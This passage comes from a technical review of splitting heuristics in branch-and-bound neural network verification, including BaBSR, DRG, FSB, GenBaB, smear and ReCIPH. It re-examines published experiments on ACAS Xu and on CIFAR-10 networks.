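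De Palma and colleagues say that their main score replaces a maximum in BaBSR with a minimum, so that it favours splits that help in both cases, but the formulas they print have the opposite effect. Take a neuron with A = −1, b = 1 and range [−2, 2]. Its contribution to the constant rises by 0.5 in the active case and by 1.5 in the inactive case. BaBSR's formula gives 0.5, the smaller change, while the new formula gives 1.5, the larger. This happens because both scores subtract the contribution after the split from the one before it, so a rise counts as negative. This reversal matters less than it would in a rule without trials, because the final choice depends on the bounds in step 2.

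The default rule in α,β-CROWN is a variant called k-FSB. According to *Closing the Loop*, it shortlists the k neurons with the highest BaBSR scores. A small k keeps each decision quick but makes the search depend more on those scores.

### DRG: the error at the worst point

Li and colleagues' rule, the directional relaxation gap or DRG, requires no trials. Like FSB, it can run inside α,β-CROWN. At each open problem, the verifier does the following:

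1. Find the worst point from the signs of the input coefficients.
2. Find each unstable neuron's z at that point.
3. Give a neuron with a negative output coefficient the score |A| × (value of its upper line − true output).
4. Give every other neuron a score of zero.
5. Split the neuron with the highest score.

If a neuron uses its upper line, its DRG score is its exact share of the gap between the real margin and the linear bound at the worst point. For these neurons, DRG has the same form as BaBSR but uses the worst point instead of z = b. In the earlier two-neuron example, this difference leads DRG to select the neuron whose split proves the property, while BaBSR selects the other one.

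Applying all four rules to the three-neuron network gives a different picture:

| Rule | First neuron | Third neuron | Neuron to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 1/6 | 1/6 | tie |
| DeepSplit, direct part only | 1/6 | 5/12 | third |
| DeepSplit, full score | 1 | 5/12 | first |
| FSB, lower of the two new bounds | 0.07 | −0.1 | first |
| DRG | 1/6 | 1/3 | third |

Only splitting the first neuron proves the property immediately. The two rules that estimate or measure the effect of a split choose that neuron, but DRG does not. DRG's mistake adds little work in such a small network, since the verifier can split the third neuron and then finish the proof by splitting the first.

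### Why DRG ignores lower lines

Step 4 deliberately discards part of the gap. Li and colleagues tune α to adjust the lower lines and reserve splits for the upper lines, which tuning α cannot change while l and u stay the same (see the previous section).

Part of this argument can be proved for a network with one hidden layer. The output max(0, z) is the largest value of αz over all α from 0 to 1. So if every unstable neuron has a positive coefficient, the true margin at each input is the largest of the linear bounds given by different slopes. By the minimax theorem, maximising over the slopes and minimising over the inputs gives the same value in either order. The best slopes therefore give the exact minimum of the margin, and no split is necessary. A gap can remain only if some neuron uses an upper line.

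When both kinds of line are present, the best slopes may still leave errors in the lower lines, and splitting one of those neurons can help. The argument also assumes that the verifier tunes its slopes. If α were fixed at 0 in the toy network from the first section, DRG would score both neurons as zero and give no guidance, because the neuron that causes the whole gap has a positive coefficient.

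#### The test of one-sided scores

To test the choice, Li and colleagues compared DRG with a two-sided version that also counts the error of the lower line when the coefficient is positive. They ran both versions in α,β-CROWN on the three CIFAR-10 networks. The averages below cover only the problems that both versions solved.

| Network | Average branches, two-sided | Average branches, one-sided | Total time, two-sided | Total time, one-sided |
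|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 43,855 | 578 | 9,965 s | 2,939 s |
| Wide | 1,334 | 227 | 4,614 s | 3,092 s |
| Deep | 976 | 9 | 790 s | 707 s |

The one-sided version did better on all three networks, but a limited number of hard problems produced the large reductions. A count of individual problems makes this clearer:

| Network | One-sided needed fewer branches | Equal | Two-sided needed fewer branches |
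|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61 | 34 | 1 |
| Wide | 49 | 47 | 0 |
| Deep | 14 | 86 | 0 |
| Total printed by Li and colleagues | 63 | 133 | 0 |
| Actual total | 124 | 167 | 1 |

The printed totals match the sums for Wide and Deep alone, so they leave out Base. Li and colleagues' overall times of 5,405 and 3,799 seconds omit it too. With Base included, the one-sided version takes 56% less time in total, not the reported 29.7%. The mistake therefore understates the one-sided version's advantage, but it also hides the only problem on which the two-sided version won.

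On Deep, the two versions needed the same number of branches for 86 of 100 problems, and the time fell by only about a tenth. Most of these problems need few or no splits, so even a perfect rule could not save much time on them. On Base, DRG's average of 578 branches covers only the problems that both versions solved. Its average across all Base problems was 48,757.

The individual results are consistent, so this is still good evidence for ignoring lower lines in a verifier that tunes its slopes. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test with fixed slopes, where their argument would no longer apply. The idea is not entirely new. BaBSR's h term, the backup score in FSB and the direct score in DeepSplit all count errors only from upper lines, but for a different reason. When the two lines are parallel, the lower line passes through the origin and adds no constant to the bound.

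### GenBaB: scores beyond ReLU

Many networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, or multiply two neurons together, which makes splitting harder. Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two linear pieces, but a sigmoid stays curved wherever the verifier cuts it, so a split reduces the relaxation error without removing it. The verifier also has to choose where to cut, as well as which neuron to split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a framework called GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN.

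To position the cut, GenBaB looks for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It does this calculation in advance for many possible ranges and stores the results in a table, and during the search the verifier looks up the closest range. Building the table took between 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 761 seconds for an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences, but each network needs only one table.

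To choose the neuron, GenBaB estimates the bound on each side of the cut:

1. Replace the relaxation lines of the functions that the neuron feeds into with the tighter lines for that side.
2. Recompute the neuron's coefficient and the constant, using stored results for all later layers.
3. Replace the neuron with a linear function of the network's inputs, which the verifier saved during its first attempt at a proof.
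4. Minimise the result over the input box with the usual closed formula.

The third step takes a shortcut past all the earlier layers, which is why the score is called "bound propagation with shortcuts", or BBPS. BaBSR drops the linear terms that remain at this stage, so it in effect measures the error at z = b. BBPS keeps those terms and evaluates them over the input region. BBPS still leaves out the indirect effect, because GenBaB does not update the ranges of other neurons after a split.

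Shi and colleagues compared BBPS with a version of BaBSR they had extended to other functions. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10, kept up to 100 harder problems for each network, and limited the verifier to 300 seconds per problem. The table shows how many problems the verifier solved on some of these networks.

| Function and network | Extended BaBSR, cut at the midpoint | BBPS, cut at the midpoint | BBPS, cut from the table |
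|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 layers of 100 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 500 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

The first two columns of results differ only in the score, and both scores use relaxation coefficients. The large gains, especially for sine, therefore come from a better estimate of a split's effect, not from a different kind of sensitivity. The gains do not extend to the larger GeLU network.

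BBPS had a smaller advantage over FSB when Shi and colleagues allowed only ReLU splits. The two solved the same number of problems on four vision transformers, which are image classifiers that also contain multiplications and other nonlinear functions. On a benchmark on planning power plant output, BBPS solved 21 of the 22 solvable problems and FSB solved 18.

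## Evidence from splitting the input

Input splits allow a cleaner comparison of sensitivities than neuron splits do. A rule for neuron splits has to estimate both the sensitivity and the error that the split would remove, whereas most rules for input splits multiply the sensitivity by the width of the input's range. If two such input rules choose different inputs, it is because they estimate the sensitivity differently.

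### The gradient bound and the smear score

ReluVal, an input-splitting verifier from 2018, does not rely on the gradient at one point. It computes a gradient bound, an interval that contains the derivative at every input in the region. For each input, it takes the largest absolute value U that the interval allows. Rubies-Royo and colleagues give its splitting score as

smear = U × width of the input's range.

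ReluVal halves the range of the input with the highest smear to shorten the box in the direction the network might stretch it most.

The gradient bound comes from a backward pass that uses intervals instead of single numbers:

1. Start with the weights in the row c, each as an interval with equal ends.
2. Multiply each interval by the neuron's gate, which is 1 if the neuron is always active, 0 if it is always inactive, and [0, 1] if it is unstable.
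3. Multiply by the weight matrix and add up the results. A negative weight swaps the ends of an interval.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

In the earlier two-neuron example, the margin is 3.6 − max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂), where z₁ = x₁ + 1.5x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 2x₂. Both neurons are unstable, so step 2 gives [−1, 0] for each. The derivative with respect to x₁ then lies in [−1, 0] + [−1, 0] = [−2, 0], and the derivative with respect to x₂ lies in [−1.5, 0] + [0, 2] = [−1.5, 2]. Both intervals are as narrow as possible, because the region contains all four combinations of active and inactive neurons. U is 2 for both inputs, so their smears are equal. The two possible splits also gave nearly equal bounds, −0.03 and 0.03.

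Smear works well here because it matches how the linear relaxation behaves. As calculated earlier, the lower bound on the margin in this example falls at a rate of 2 as either range widens on both sides. The match is exact in any network with one hidden layer if every neuron reduces the margin and has a symmetric range, l = −u. For one input, let P be the sum of the positive terms in its derivative when all gates are open, and let N be the total size of the negative terms. The gradient bound is then [−N, P]. Every relaxation gate is 1/2, so the input's coefficient lowers the bound at a rate of |P − N|/2, and the constants of the upper lines lower it at a rate of (P + N)/2. These rates add up to the larger of P and N, which is U.

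Neurify came from the same group as ReluVal and appeared in the same year. According to Durand's *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (2025), Neurify uses smear to rank hidden neurons instead of inputs, then bounds the resulting problems with a linear program.

### Why the gradient bound loosens with depth

Interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between quantities. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives a simple example. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], although x − x is always 0. The same problem affects the gates in a backward pass and compounds from layer to layer.

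Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and every hidden layer has two neurons. In the first layer, their z values are x and −x. In each later layer, one neuron takes the difference between the two previous outputs and the other takes the opposite difference. Because max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, the z values in every layer are again x and −x. If the last layer adds the difference of its outputs to the margin, the network passes x through unchanged, and the true derivative is 1.

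For two hidden layers, the gates turn the starting weights 1 and −1 into [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. The weights between the layers then combine them into [0, 2] and [−2, 0], and the first layer combines those into [0, 4].

| Hidden layers | True derivative | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| 2 | 1 | [0, 4] |
| 3 | 1 | [0, 8] |
| 6 | 1 | [0, 64] |

At any nonzero x, exactly one neuron in each layer is active, but the interval calculation allows both to be active at once, so it counts paths that can never be open together. A gradient at a single point has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out every path closed there.

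In a random network, the growth can be much faster. Suppose each hidden layer has n neurons, all unstable, and the weights are Gaussian with variance 2/n. The intervals widen by a factor of about 2√(n/π) at each layer, because the absolute values of the weights add up while the signed weights largely cancel. With 50 neurons per layer, the factor is about 8, so over the five steps between six hidden layers the intervals become about 32,000 times wider, while the real gradient keeps the same average size.

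If every input's interval grew by the same factor, the ranking would not change. But the calculation also hides real differences between inputs. Each U becomes close to a weighted sum of the absolute weights from that input to the 50 first-layer neurons, and these sums typically vary by only about 11% between inputs. Smear would then mostly just choose the widest input. The effect should be weaker in practice because trained networks have many stable neurons and less uniform weights. It also weakens during the search, as smaller regions contain fewer unstable neurons.

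#### How a loose bound can change the split

A second input y, also in [−1, 1], shows the effect on a split. Let two identical first-layer neurons both compute max(0, y), and let the later layers pass their outputs on unchanged. The margin is

2 + (the output of the network for x) + 3 max(0, y) − 3 max(0, y).

The two terms in y cancel, so the true minimum is 1. The linear relaxation treats the identical neurons separately, so its lower bound is −0.5 even with the best slopes. Halving the range of y makes both neurons stable and proves the property. Halving the range of x leaves the bound at −0.5 in the lower half.

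The table gives each input's score when x passes through two hidden layers. Every score is a sensitivity times the width of 2.

| Sensitivity | Score for x | Score for y | Input to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete gradient | 2 | 0 | x |
| Gradient bound (smear) | 8 | 6 | x |
| Rate at which the lower bound falls as the range widens on both sides | 2 | 3 | y |

If x had only one hidden layer, its smear would be 4 and the rule would correctly split y. The extra layer doubles x's smear without changing what the network computes. The mistake wastes only one split, because halving x makes all its neurons stable and reduces its smear to 1. The concrete gradient does far worse because the derivative for y is zero everywhere. A verifier that used it would keep halving x and never finish the proof.

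### Smear against shadow prices

Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared smear with their shadow-price rule. They ran both rules on the ten standard ACAS Xu properties in the same verifier, which bounded each region with linear programs. The time limit was three hours per network. The table leaves out property 7, on which both rules timed out.

| Property | Networks | Result | Nodes with smear | Nodes with shadow prices | Time relative to smear |
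|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Proved | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 34 | Violated, with some timeouts | 17,619 | 6,927 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 42 | Proved | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 42 | Proved | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1 | Proved | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 1 | Proved with shadow prices only | over 1,808 | 1,210 | under 0.68 |
| 8 | 1 | Violated | 95 | 245 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 1 | Proved | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
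| 10 | 1 | Proved | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

Shadow prices needed fewer nodes on all six properties that both rules proved, though the reduction was usually modest. It ranged from 2% on property 4 to 65% on property 3, and the combined total fell by 19%, from 7,332 to 5,956.

The networks violate properties 2 and 8, so the search ends as soon as it finds a counterexample. On property 2, smear timed out on four networks and shadow prices on two. On the 30 networks that both rules solved, the counts were closer, at 799 nodes for smear and 553 for shadow prices. Property 8 is the only clear win for smear, but it involves one network and is weak evidence about which rule is better for proofs. The verifier searches depth first, so the node count depends partly on which half of a region it happens to explore first. It also accepts a counterexample only in a region with no unstable neurons, whereas a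 verifier that tests the worst point at every step could stop much sooner.

### Smear against relaxation coefficients

*ReCIPH* (2022) introduced a score that uses relaxation coefficients and therefore needs no separate gradient computation. The name stands for "relational coefficients for input partitioning heuristic". In the formula that Durand gives, a is the input's coefficient in the linear lower bound on the output and a′ is its coefficient in the linear upper bound:

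score = width × |a + a′| / 2.

If the property requires several outputs to be positive, the rule averages their scores. If one positive output is enough, the rule uses the score of the output closest to being positive.

Durand tested the rule in PyRAT, which uses DeepPoly bounds, on ACAS Xu networks for which the properties hold. He compared it with smear and with halving the widest input. The table shows the total number of regions PyRAT analysed.

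| Property | Networks | Widest input | Smear | ReCIPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 68,467 | 16,521 | 15,289 |
| 3 | 42 | 319,306 | 209,924 | 16,140 |
| 4 | 42 | 25,906 | 2,206 | 1,828 |
| 5 | 1 | 142,637 | 29,169 | 7,023 |
| 9 | 1 | 3,055 | 3,877 | 2,395 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,331 | 217 | 335 |

ReCIPH needed the fewest regions on five of the six properties. On the sixth, property 10, smear needed about a third fewer than ReCIPH. Most of ReCIPH's advantage over smear comes from property 3, where it needed a thirteenth as many regions. That property accounts for 80% of all the regions that smear produced. On the other five properties together, ReCIPH needed 26,870 regions and smear needed 51,990.

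The abstract of *ReCIPH* reports "up to one to two orders of magnitude" fewer subproblems. Durand's results support this only in comparison with splitting the widest input. On ACAS Xu, the largest reduction compared with that rule is about 20-fold. The larger reductions come from a network that detects failures in the mooring lines of offshore platforms, which has seven inputs and three layers of 25 neurons. With ReLU neurons and DeepPoly bounds, ReCIPH reduced the number of regions by a factor of 3 to 7. With sigmoid neurons, it reduced them from 147 to 5 and from 1,613 to 23 on two properties that hold, and from 1,446,538 to 1,855 on one that does not. Durand did not test smear on these networks.

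#### How much time a gradient bound takes

Smear also increased the time spent on each region. On one network with property 4, computing gradients took 39 of 51 seconds. ERAN, the original implementation of DeepPoly, reduces this work by first splitting several inputs into several parts each, but computing gradients still took 19 of 28 seconds.

These figures seem to contradict the earlier estimate that computing a gradient adds little work when the verifier recomputes all hidden ranges. In principle, a gradient bound needs only one backward pass with two numbers per entry, while an ACAS Xu analysis needs about 501 linear bounds. The measured overhead therefore probably comes from how these programs compute the gradient bound rather than from the method itself. Durand also found that PyRAT with ReCIPH took about 30% as long in total as ERAN's default method on property 1, 15% on property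 3 and 20% on property 4. But ERAN and PyRAT are different programs, so the region counts are better evidence about the splitting rules.

#### Differences between the two ACAS Xu experiments

The two experiments also show how much the bounding method matters. For property 3, smear produced 464 nodes with linear programs and 209,924 regions with DeepPoly. The verifiers differ in other ways, but the tighter bounds from linear programs most likely explain a gap this large. A better splitting rule gave a much smaller reduction in both experiments. A rule's advantage in one verifier may therefore not carry over to another.

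#### When the two coefficients cancel

ReCIPH adds the lower and upper coefficients before it takes the absolute value, so coefficients with opposite signs can cancel. In the network above, this happens to y if both bounds use the same lower slope α. The coefficient on y is then 3α − 1.5 in the lower bound and 1.5 − 3α in the upper bound. These sum to zero, so the rule would keep halving x and never finish, as splitting by the concrete gradient does.

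Taking the absolute values first would fix this example for most slopes. With α = 1, for instance, both coefficients have size 1.5. But with the best slope, α = 1/2, both are zero, even though widening the range of y still lowers the bound. The example is artificial, because a real network is unlikely to contain two identical neurons that cancel exactly. Partial cancellation is more plausible, and it would make ReCIPH undervalue an input rather than ignore it.

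### The gradient of the network against the gradient of the enclosure

Koller and colleagues compared a rule that uses the concrete gradient at the centre of the region with one that uses the derivative of the enclosure's size.

Their enclosure is a zonotope, which consists of a centre point plus a sum of vectors called generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Some generators come from the inputs, and every unstable neuron adds another for its relaxation error. The size of the zonotope is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of its generators. For an input with radius r (half the width of its range), the two scores are

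- r × the length of the gradient of the outputs at the centre, and
- r × the derivative of the enclosure's size with respect to r.

The network with inputs x and y shows the difference when y ranges over [−r, r]. The zonotope replaces each copy of max(0, y) with 0.5y + r/4, plus or minus an error of r/4. The terms in y cancel, but each neuron adds an error generator of size 0.75r to the margin. The enclosure therefore grows with r, and y gets a positive score even though its concrete gradient is zero.

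The tests used ACAS Xu (six hidden layers) and safeNLP (one).

| Benchmark and rule | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Average subproblems | Most subproblems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, gradient at the centre | 136 | 47 | 8,580.5 | 430,403 | 1.8 s |
| ACAS Xu, gradient of the enclosure | 138 | 47 | 620.3 | 36,134 | 0.8 s |
| safeNLP, gradient at the centre | 297 | 647 | 6,334.1 | 177,123 | 0.4 s |
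| safeNLP, gradient of the enclosure | 311 | 652 | 1,478.1 | 138,367 | 0.3 s |

Using the enclosure's gradient to guide splitting reduced the average number of subproblems by a factor of 14 on ACAS Xu and 4 on safeNLP. Running time fell much less, perhaps because the verifier bounds up to 1,024 subproblems at once on a graphics processor, so shrinking an already small batch saves little time.

The comparison covers more than input splits, because the verifier can also split neurons. For neurons, each rule has a matching score that uses the relaxation error in place of the radius. Both rules also ran with a procedure that removes inputs already known to be safe. Both scores are based on all the network's outputs together, not just the margin, so neither is specific to the property.

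The better rule here is a gradient, which the verifier computes by differentiation. The experiment therefore shows that a rule that describes the relaxed network can be more useful than one that describes the real network, not that gradients are worse than coefficients. The other experiments fit this interpretation. Shadow prices are derivatives of bounds from linear programs, and the coefficients in ReCIPH are derivatives of linear bounds with respect to the inputs. A gradient bound falls in between because it describes the real network's slopes but depends on which neurons the verifier's ranges leave unstable.

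None of these studies tests the effect of depth. All the ACAS Xu networks have the same architecture. Koller and colleagues' larger improvement on the six-layer networks could have other causes, because safeNLP also has more inputs and different properties. The studies also don't directly compare relaxation coefficients with a gradient at one point, since Durand tested gradient bounds and Koller and colleagues did not test coefficients.

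### Input scores in current verifiers

Several leading verifiers now use information from the relaxation to choose input splits. Durand reports that PyRAT, which came second overall in the 2024 competition, used ReCIPH on six of the 12 regular benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks have two to five inputs and others have several hundred. One with five inputs includes networks with up to 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN has used a similar score, called "sb-fast", since September 2022, according to Durand, who had not found a description of it in the literature.

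Other rules apply the same idea to different quantities. Durand describes a 2022 method by Kern and colleagues that averages the coefficients linking the inputs to unstable hidden neurons to find the input that most affects whether those neurons are active. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) splits inputs according to how sensitive the computed approximation is to them.

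*Closing the Loop* extends such scores to systems in which a neural network controls a machine over many time steps. Its gradient-based score ranks input splits and neuron splits together. Unlike smear and ReCIPH, the score as described does not multiply by the width of the range. The paper's splitting experiment compares where to split and does not compare ways of scoring the candidates. One version could split only the starting state, while the other could also split the system's state at later steps. After both had produced 96 subproblems, the second version's final set of possible states was 1.4 times smaller on one benchmark and 1.7 times smaller on another, but it took 15 to 25% longer.

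#### Cutting at an angle

An input split normally cuts the box at a right angle to one input's axis. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine instead use the coefficients in a hidden neuron's linear bounds to choose the cut's direction.

Their example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y in [0, 1] as x + max(0, y − x). The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. If the verifier repeatedly halves x towards 1 while y ranges over [a, 1], the upper bound after n halvings is

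1 + 1 / ((1 − a)2ⁿ + 1).

With ordinary splits, the bound gets closer to 1 but never reaches it. A single cut along the line y = x makes the neuron stable on both sides and lets the verifier finish the proof. The example depends on the threshold being exactly 1, because ordinary splits would eventually prove any limit above 1.

Hjort and Rezine's verifier, DCut, needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal on 93.53% of the ACAS Xu problems. In one case for property 3, it completed the proof with 64 verified subproblems, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster on only 11.59% of the problems, because it has to solve linear programs to find the new input ranges. It also uses Neurify's linear relaxation and keeps neuron bounds from earlier steps, so the angled cuts may not be responsible for the whole reduction in subproblems.

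#### Removing inputs without a split

The verifier can also use the coefficients to shrink a region before splitting it again. The property holds wherever the linear lower bound is positive, so the verifier only needs to keep the inputs where the bound is zero or negative. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives a closed formula for the smallest box that contains all these inputs.

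In the two-neuron example, the linear bound is 0.85 − x₁ + 0.25x₂, and both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The bound can be zero or negative only if x₁ is at least 0.6 and x₂ is at most 0.6. The remaining box, with x₁ in [0.6, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 0.6], covers 16% of the original area. Recomputing the neuron ranges and upper lines over this box raises the lower bound from −0.4 to about 0.33, which proves the property without any split.

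Zhou and colleagues added this technique to α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu, shrinking the boxes reduced the number of subproblems from 7,154,387 to 3,124,100 and the total time from 281 to 151 seconds. A more thorough version, which also uses the linear bounds to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons directly, reduced the number to 1,533,068 but took 169 seconds.

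## Evidence from splitting neurons in networks of different depth

Neuron splits provide a better test of depth's effect than input splits do, because researchers have run the same splitting rules on both the three-layer and the five-layer CIFAR-10 networks. Li and colleagues compared concrete gradients with relaxation coefficients on the Wide and Deep networks. The gradients did far worse on both, but it is much less clear that depth was the reason.

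### Replacing the coefficients with gradients

The experiment starts from DRG, which multiplies the size of a neuron's coefficient by the error of its upper line at the worst point. Li and colleagues changed one part of this score at a time. One version replaces the coefficients with concrete gradients at the worst point. Two others keep the coefficients but replace the error term, one with the error at the centre of the input box and the other with the intercept, the height of the upper line at z = 0, which does not depend on any particular input. All versions ran in α,β-CROWN on 100 problems per network.

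| Version | Deep: mean branches (median) | Deep: mean time | Wide: mean branches (median) | Wide: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRG | 8 (0) | 7.1 s | 52,884 (4) | 30.9 s |
| Gradient at the worst point | 310,939 (44) | 212.1 s | 695,209 (984,787) | 398.0 s |
| Coefficient, error at the centre | 11 (0) | 7.5 s | 79,847 (4) | 45.1 s |
| Coefficient, intercept | 11,385 (0) | 14.9 s | 96,097 (3) | 55.2 s |

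The verifier took 30 times as long with gradients as with coefficients on Deep, and 13 times as long on Wide. Changing where it measured the error mattered much less. On a typical problem this made almost no difference, since all three versions with coefficients have a median of 0 branches on Deep and 3 or 4 on Wide.

### DRG, BaBSR and FSB on four networks

Li and colleagues also compared DRG with two established rules, BaBSR and FSB. All three use relaxation coefficients, so the comparison tests the rest of the score. The fourth network, ConvBig, classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection.

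| Network | Rule | Mean branches (median) | Mean time (median) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR | 63,474 (52) | 40.66 s (3.93) | 5% |
| | DRG | 48,757 (50) | 29.37 s (3.61) | 4% |
| | FSB | 34,936 (32) | 26.11 s (4.37) | 3% |
| Wide | BaBSR | 33,533 (5) | 25.18 s (4.39) | 3% |
| | DRG | 52,884 (4) | 30.90 s (3.04) | 4% |
| | FSB | 19,768 (3) | 19.61 s (3.43) | 2% |
| Deep | BaBSR | 1,699 (1) | 9.80 s (8.12) | 0% |
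| | DRG | 8 (0) | 7.07 s (7.04) | 0% |
| | FSB | 6 (0) | 10.27 s (10.29) | 0% |
| MNIST ConvBig | BaBSR | 911 (0) | 8.53 s (0.62) | 1% |
| | DRG | 996 (0) | 9.64 s (0.62) | 1% |
| | FSB | 651 (0) | 8.40 s (0.72) | 1% |

FSB has the lowest mean number of branches on all four networks, as expected, since it tries out candidates before choosing one. DRG, which does no trials, has the lowest median time on the three CIFAR-10 networks and ties with BaBSR on MNIST.

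DRG's mean is lower than BaBSR's on Base and Deep but higher on Wide and MNIST. On Wide, DRG needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the problems and no more time on 93%, yet its mean was 58% higher. Li and colleagues attribute the higher mean to a few difficult outliers. They also suggest that DRG is particularly effective on deeper networks, but depth can't explain why its mean is lower than BaBSR's on Base and higher on Wide, because those two networks have the same number of layers.

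#### Unfinished searches dominate the averages

The paper does not state the time limit, but it was at most about 735 seconds if the reported total includes the full time spent on each timed-out problem. On Base, DRG timed out on four problems and took 2,939 seconds on all 100 combined. On Wide, the verifier processed roughly 1,700 branches per second, so a search that ran to the limit could produce more than a million branches and add over 10,000 to the mean branch count for 100 problems.

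One extra timeout explains most of DRG's poor average on Wide. DRG timed out on one more problem than BaBSR, and its total time was 572 seconds longer, about the length of one unfinished search. The location results are also sensitive to a few timeouts. On Deep, the intercept version took about 780 seconds longer than DRG in total and produced 1.1 million more branches, which a single timeout could explain. On Wide, the extra time corresponds to roughly two timeouts for the centre version and three or four for the intercept version.

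A few outliers cannot explain the gradient result, however. The gradient version took about 20,500 seconds longer than DRG on Deep and 36,700 seconds longer on Wide. Since no problem can add more than the 735-second limit, gradients must have slowed the search on at least 28 of the 100 Deep problems and at least 50 of the Wide ones. The median on Wide supports this, since 984,787 branches would take about 560 seconds at the gradient version's average speed. The typical Wide problem therefore probably ran for most or all of the time limit.

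#### An inconsistency in the medians

DRG's median of 0 on Deep means that the verifier solved at least half of those problems without branching. The splitting rule cannot affect problems solved this way. If everything else was the same, the gradient version and BaBSR should therefore also have had medians of 0, but their medians are 44 and 1, respectively.

The verifier may omit its first round of splits from the count, in which case "0" could include problems with a few splits. If it does count them, the runs must have differed in something besides the splitting rule. The result on Wide does not have this inconsistency, because DRG's median there is above zero.

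### Does depth explain the failure?

Li and colleagues conclude that gradients vanish or become noisy in deep networks. In favour of this, the mean number of branches rose by a factor of about 39,000 on the five-layer network and only 13 on the three-layer one. But DRG needed an average of only eight branches on Deep, so any rule that struggled on even one problem would have a huge ratio there. Several changes that keep the coefficients also have much larger ratios on Deep:

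| Rule | Mean branches relative to DRG, Deep | Mean branches relative to DRG, Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient instead of coefficient | about 39,000 | 13 |
| Intercept instead of error at the worst point | about 1,400 | 1.8 |
| BaBSR | about 210 | 0.6 |
| DRG with lower-line errors included, on problems both versions solved | about 110 | 5.9 |
| Error at the centre | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The time limit also caps the ratios at very different levels. At the gradient version's speed, even a rule that timed out on every Wide problem would average about 1.3 million branches, or 24 times DRG's mean. Timing out on every Deep problem would give a ratio of over 130,000. We therefore cannot tell from these ratios which network the gradients failed on more badly.

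Measures that depend less on DRG's own result suggest the opposite. The gradient version's median was 44 on Deep and nearly a million on Wide. Its mean time was also longer on Wide, and the lower bound on the number of problems it slowed was higher. If depth were the main cause, the gradient version should have done worse on the five-layer network.

#### Why the Deep problems are easy

The Deep problems need few splits partly because of how Lu and Kumar selected them. They used a binary search to find a size of pixel change that made each proof hard but, in most cases, still possible for BaBSR. BaBSR had two hours per problem on Wide and Deep. It computed bounds with linear programs that took an average of 4.9 seconds each on Wide and 9.6 on Deep, so two hours allowed about 1,470 branches on Wide but only about 750 on Deep. BaBSR solved every problem they kept for these two networks, so the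 selection excluded Deep problems that needed more branches than that.

Wang and colleagues later took 100 problems per network from collections that included this one and ran them with a verifier that computed bounds much faster. With BaBSR, it needed an average of 509,608 branches on Base, 217,691 on Wide and 205 on Deep. Li and colleagues probably used the same problems, since the networks and the number of problems match. If so, the deep network in their comparison also had easier problems than the shallow one.

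On such easy problems, even the ratio between the branch counts of two familiar rules can vary greatly between experiments. On Deep, BaBSR needed 5 times as many branches as FSB in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but 283 times as many in Li and colleagues' experiment. On Wide, the ratios were 1.9 and 1.7, respectively.

#### How much fading or noise to expect

Li and colleagues do not report gradient sizes, so their experiment gives no direct evidence of vanishing gradients. The earlier estimate for random networks, with the number of filters as the width of a convolutional layer, gives a median stretch of 0.53 for Deep and 0.88 for Wide, which has more filters and fewer layers. A shrinkage of 12% is a poor explanation for a median of nearly a million branches, especially since splitting depends only on how the neurons are ranked.

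Noise is a more plausible problem, but it should also be milder on Wide. A neuron in the first hidden layer has two layers of gates after it in Wide and four in Deep. If 95% of the neurons active at one point in the region are also active at another, the path-counting formula from the section on gradients gives a correlation between the derivatives at the two points of 0.90 for Wide and 0.81 for Deep.

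These estimates assume random weights, and training could have made the gradients on Wide much less stable. Wide also has more neurons in its first two layers than Base, and perhaps more unstable ones. The gradient experiment did not include Base, which would have been a useful control because it has the same depth as Wide and about half as many neurons. Deep and Wide differ in their filters and the difficulty of their problems as well as in depth, so the effects of these differences can't be separated by comparing only these two networks.

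### Other explanations for the gradient result

Twenty useless splits in a row on every branch turn one problem into more than a million. Lu and Kumar found that a few poor choices at the start or in the middle of a search can greatly increase the total number of subproblems, while choices near the end matter less.

Other changes to a verifier can have similarly large effects. Henriksen and Lomuscio removed one of the two bounding methods from DeepSplit and tested it on a network with only two hidden layers. The average number of branches rose from 8,643 to about 1.47 million, even though the splitting score stayed the same. A very large increase is therefore not evidence of any particular cause, and several causes would produce one even in a shallow network.

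#### Zeros at inactive neurons

If Li and colleagues used derivatives with respect to z, as their argument about inactive neurons suggests, the gradient version would have ignored neurons that were inactive at the worst point.

The earlier two-neuron example showed that such a zero can keep the rule from selecting the neuron that causes the whole error. In a larger network, the rule could split many other neurons before that one, and the number of open problems could double with each split.

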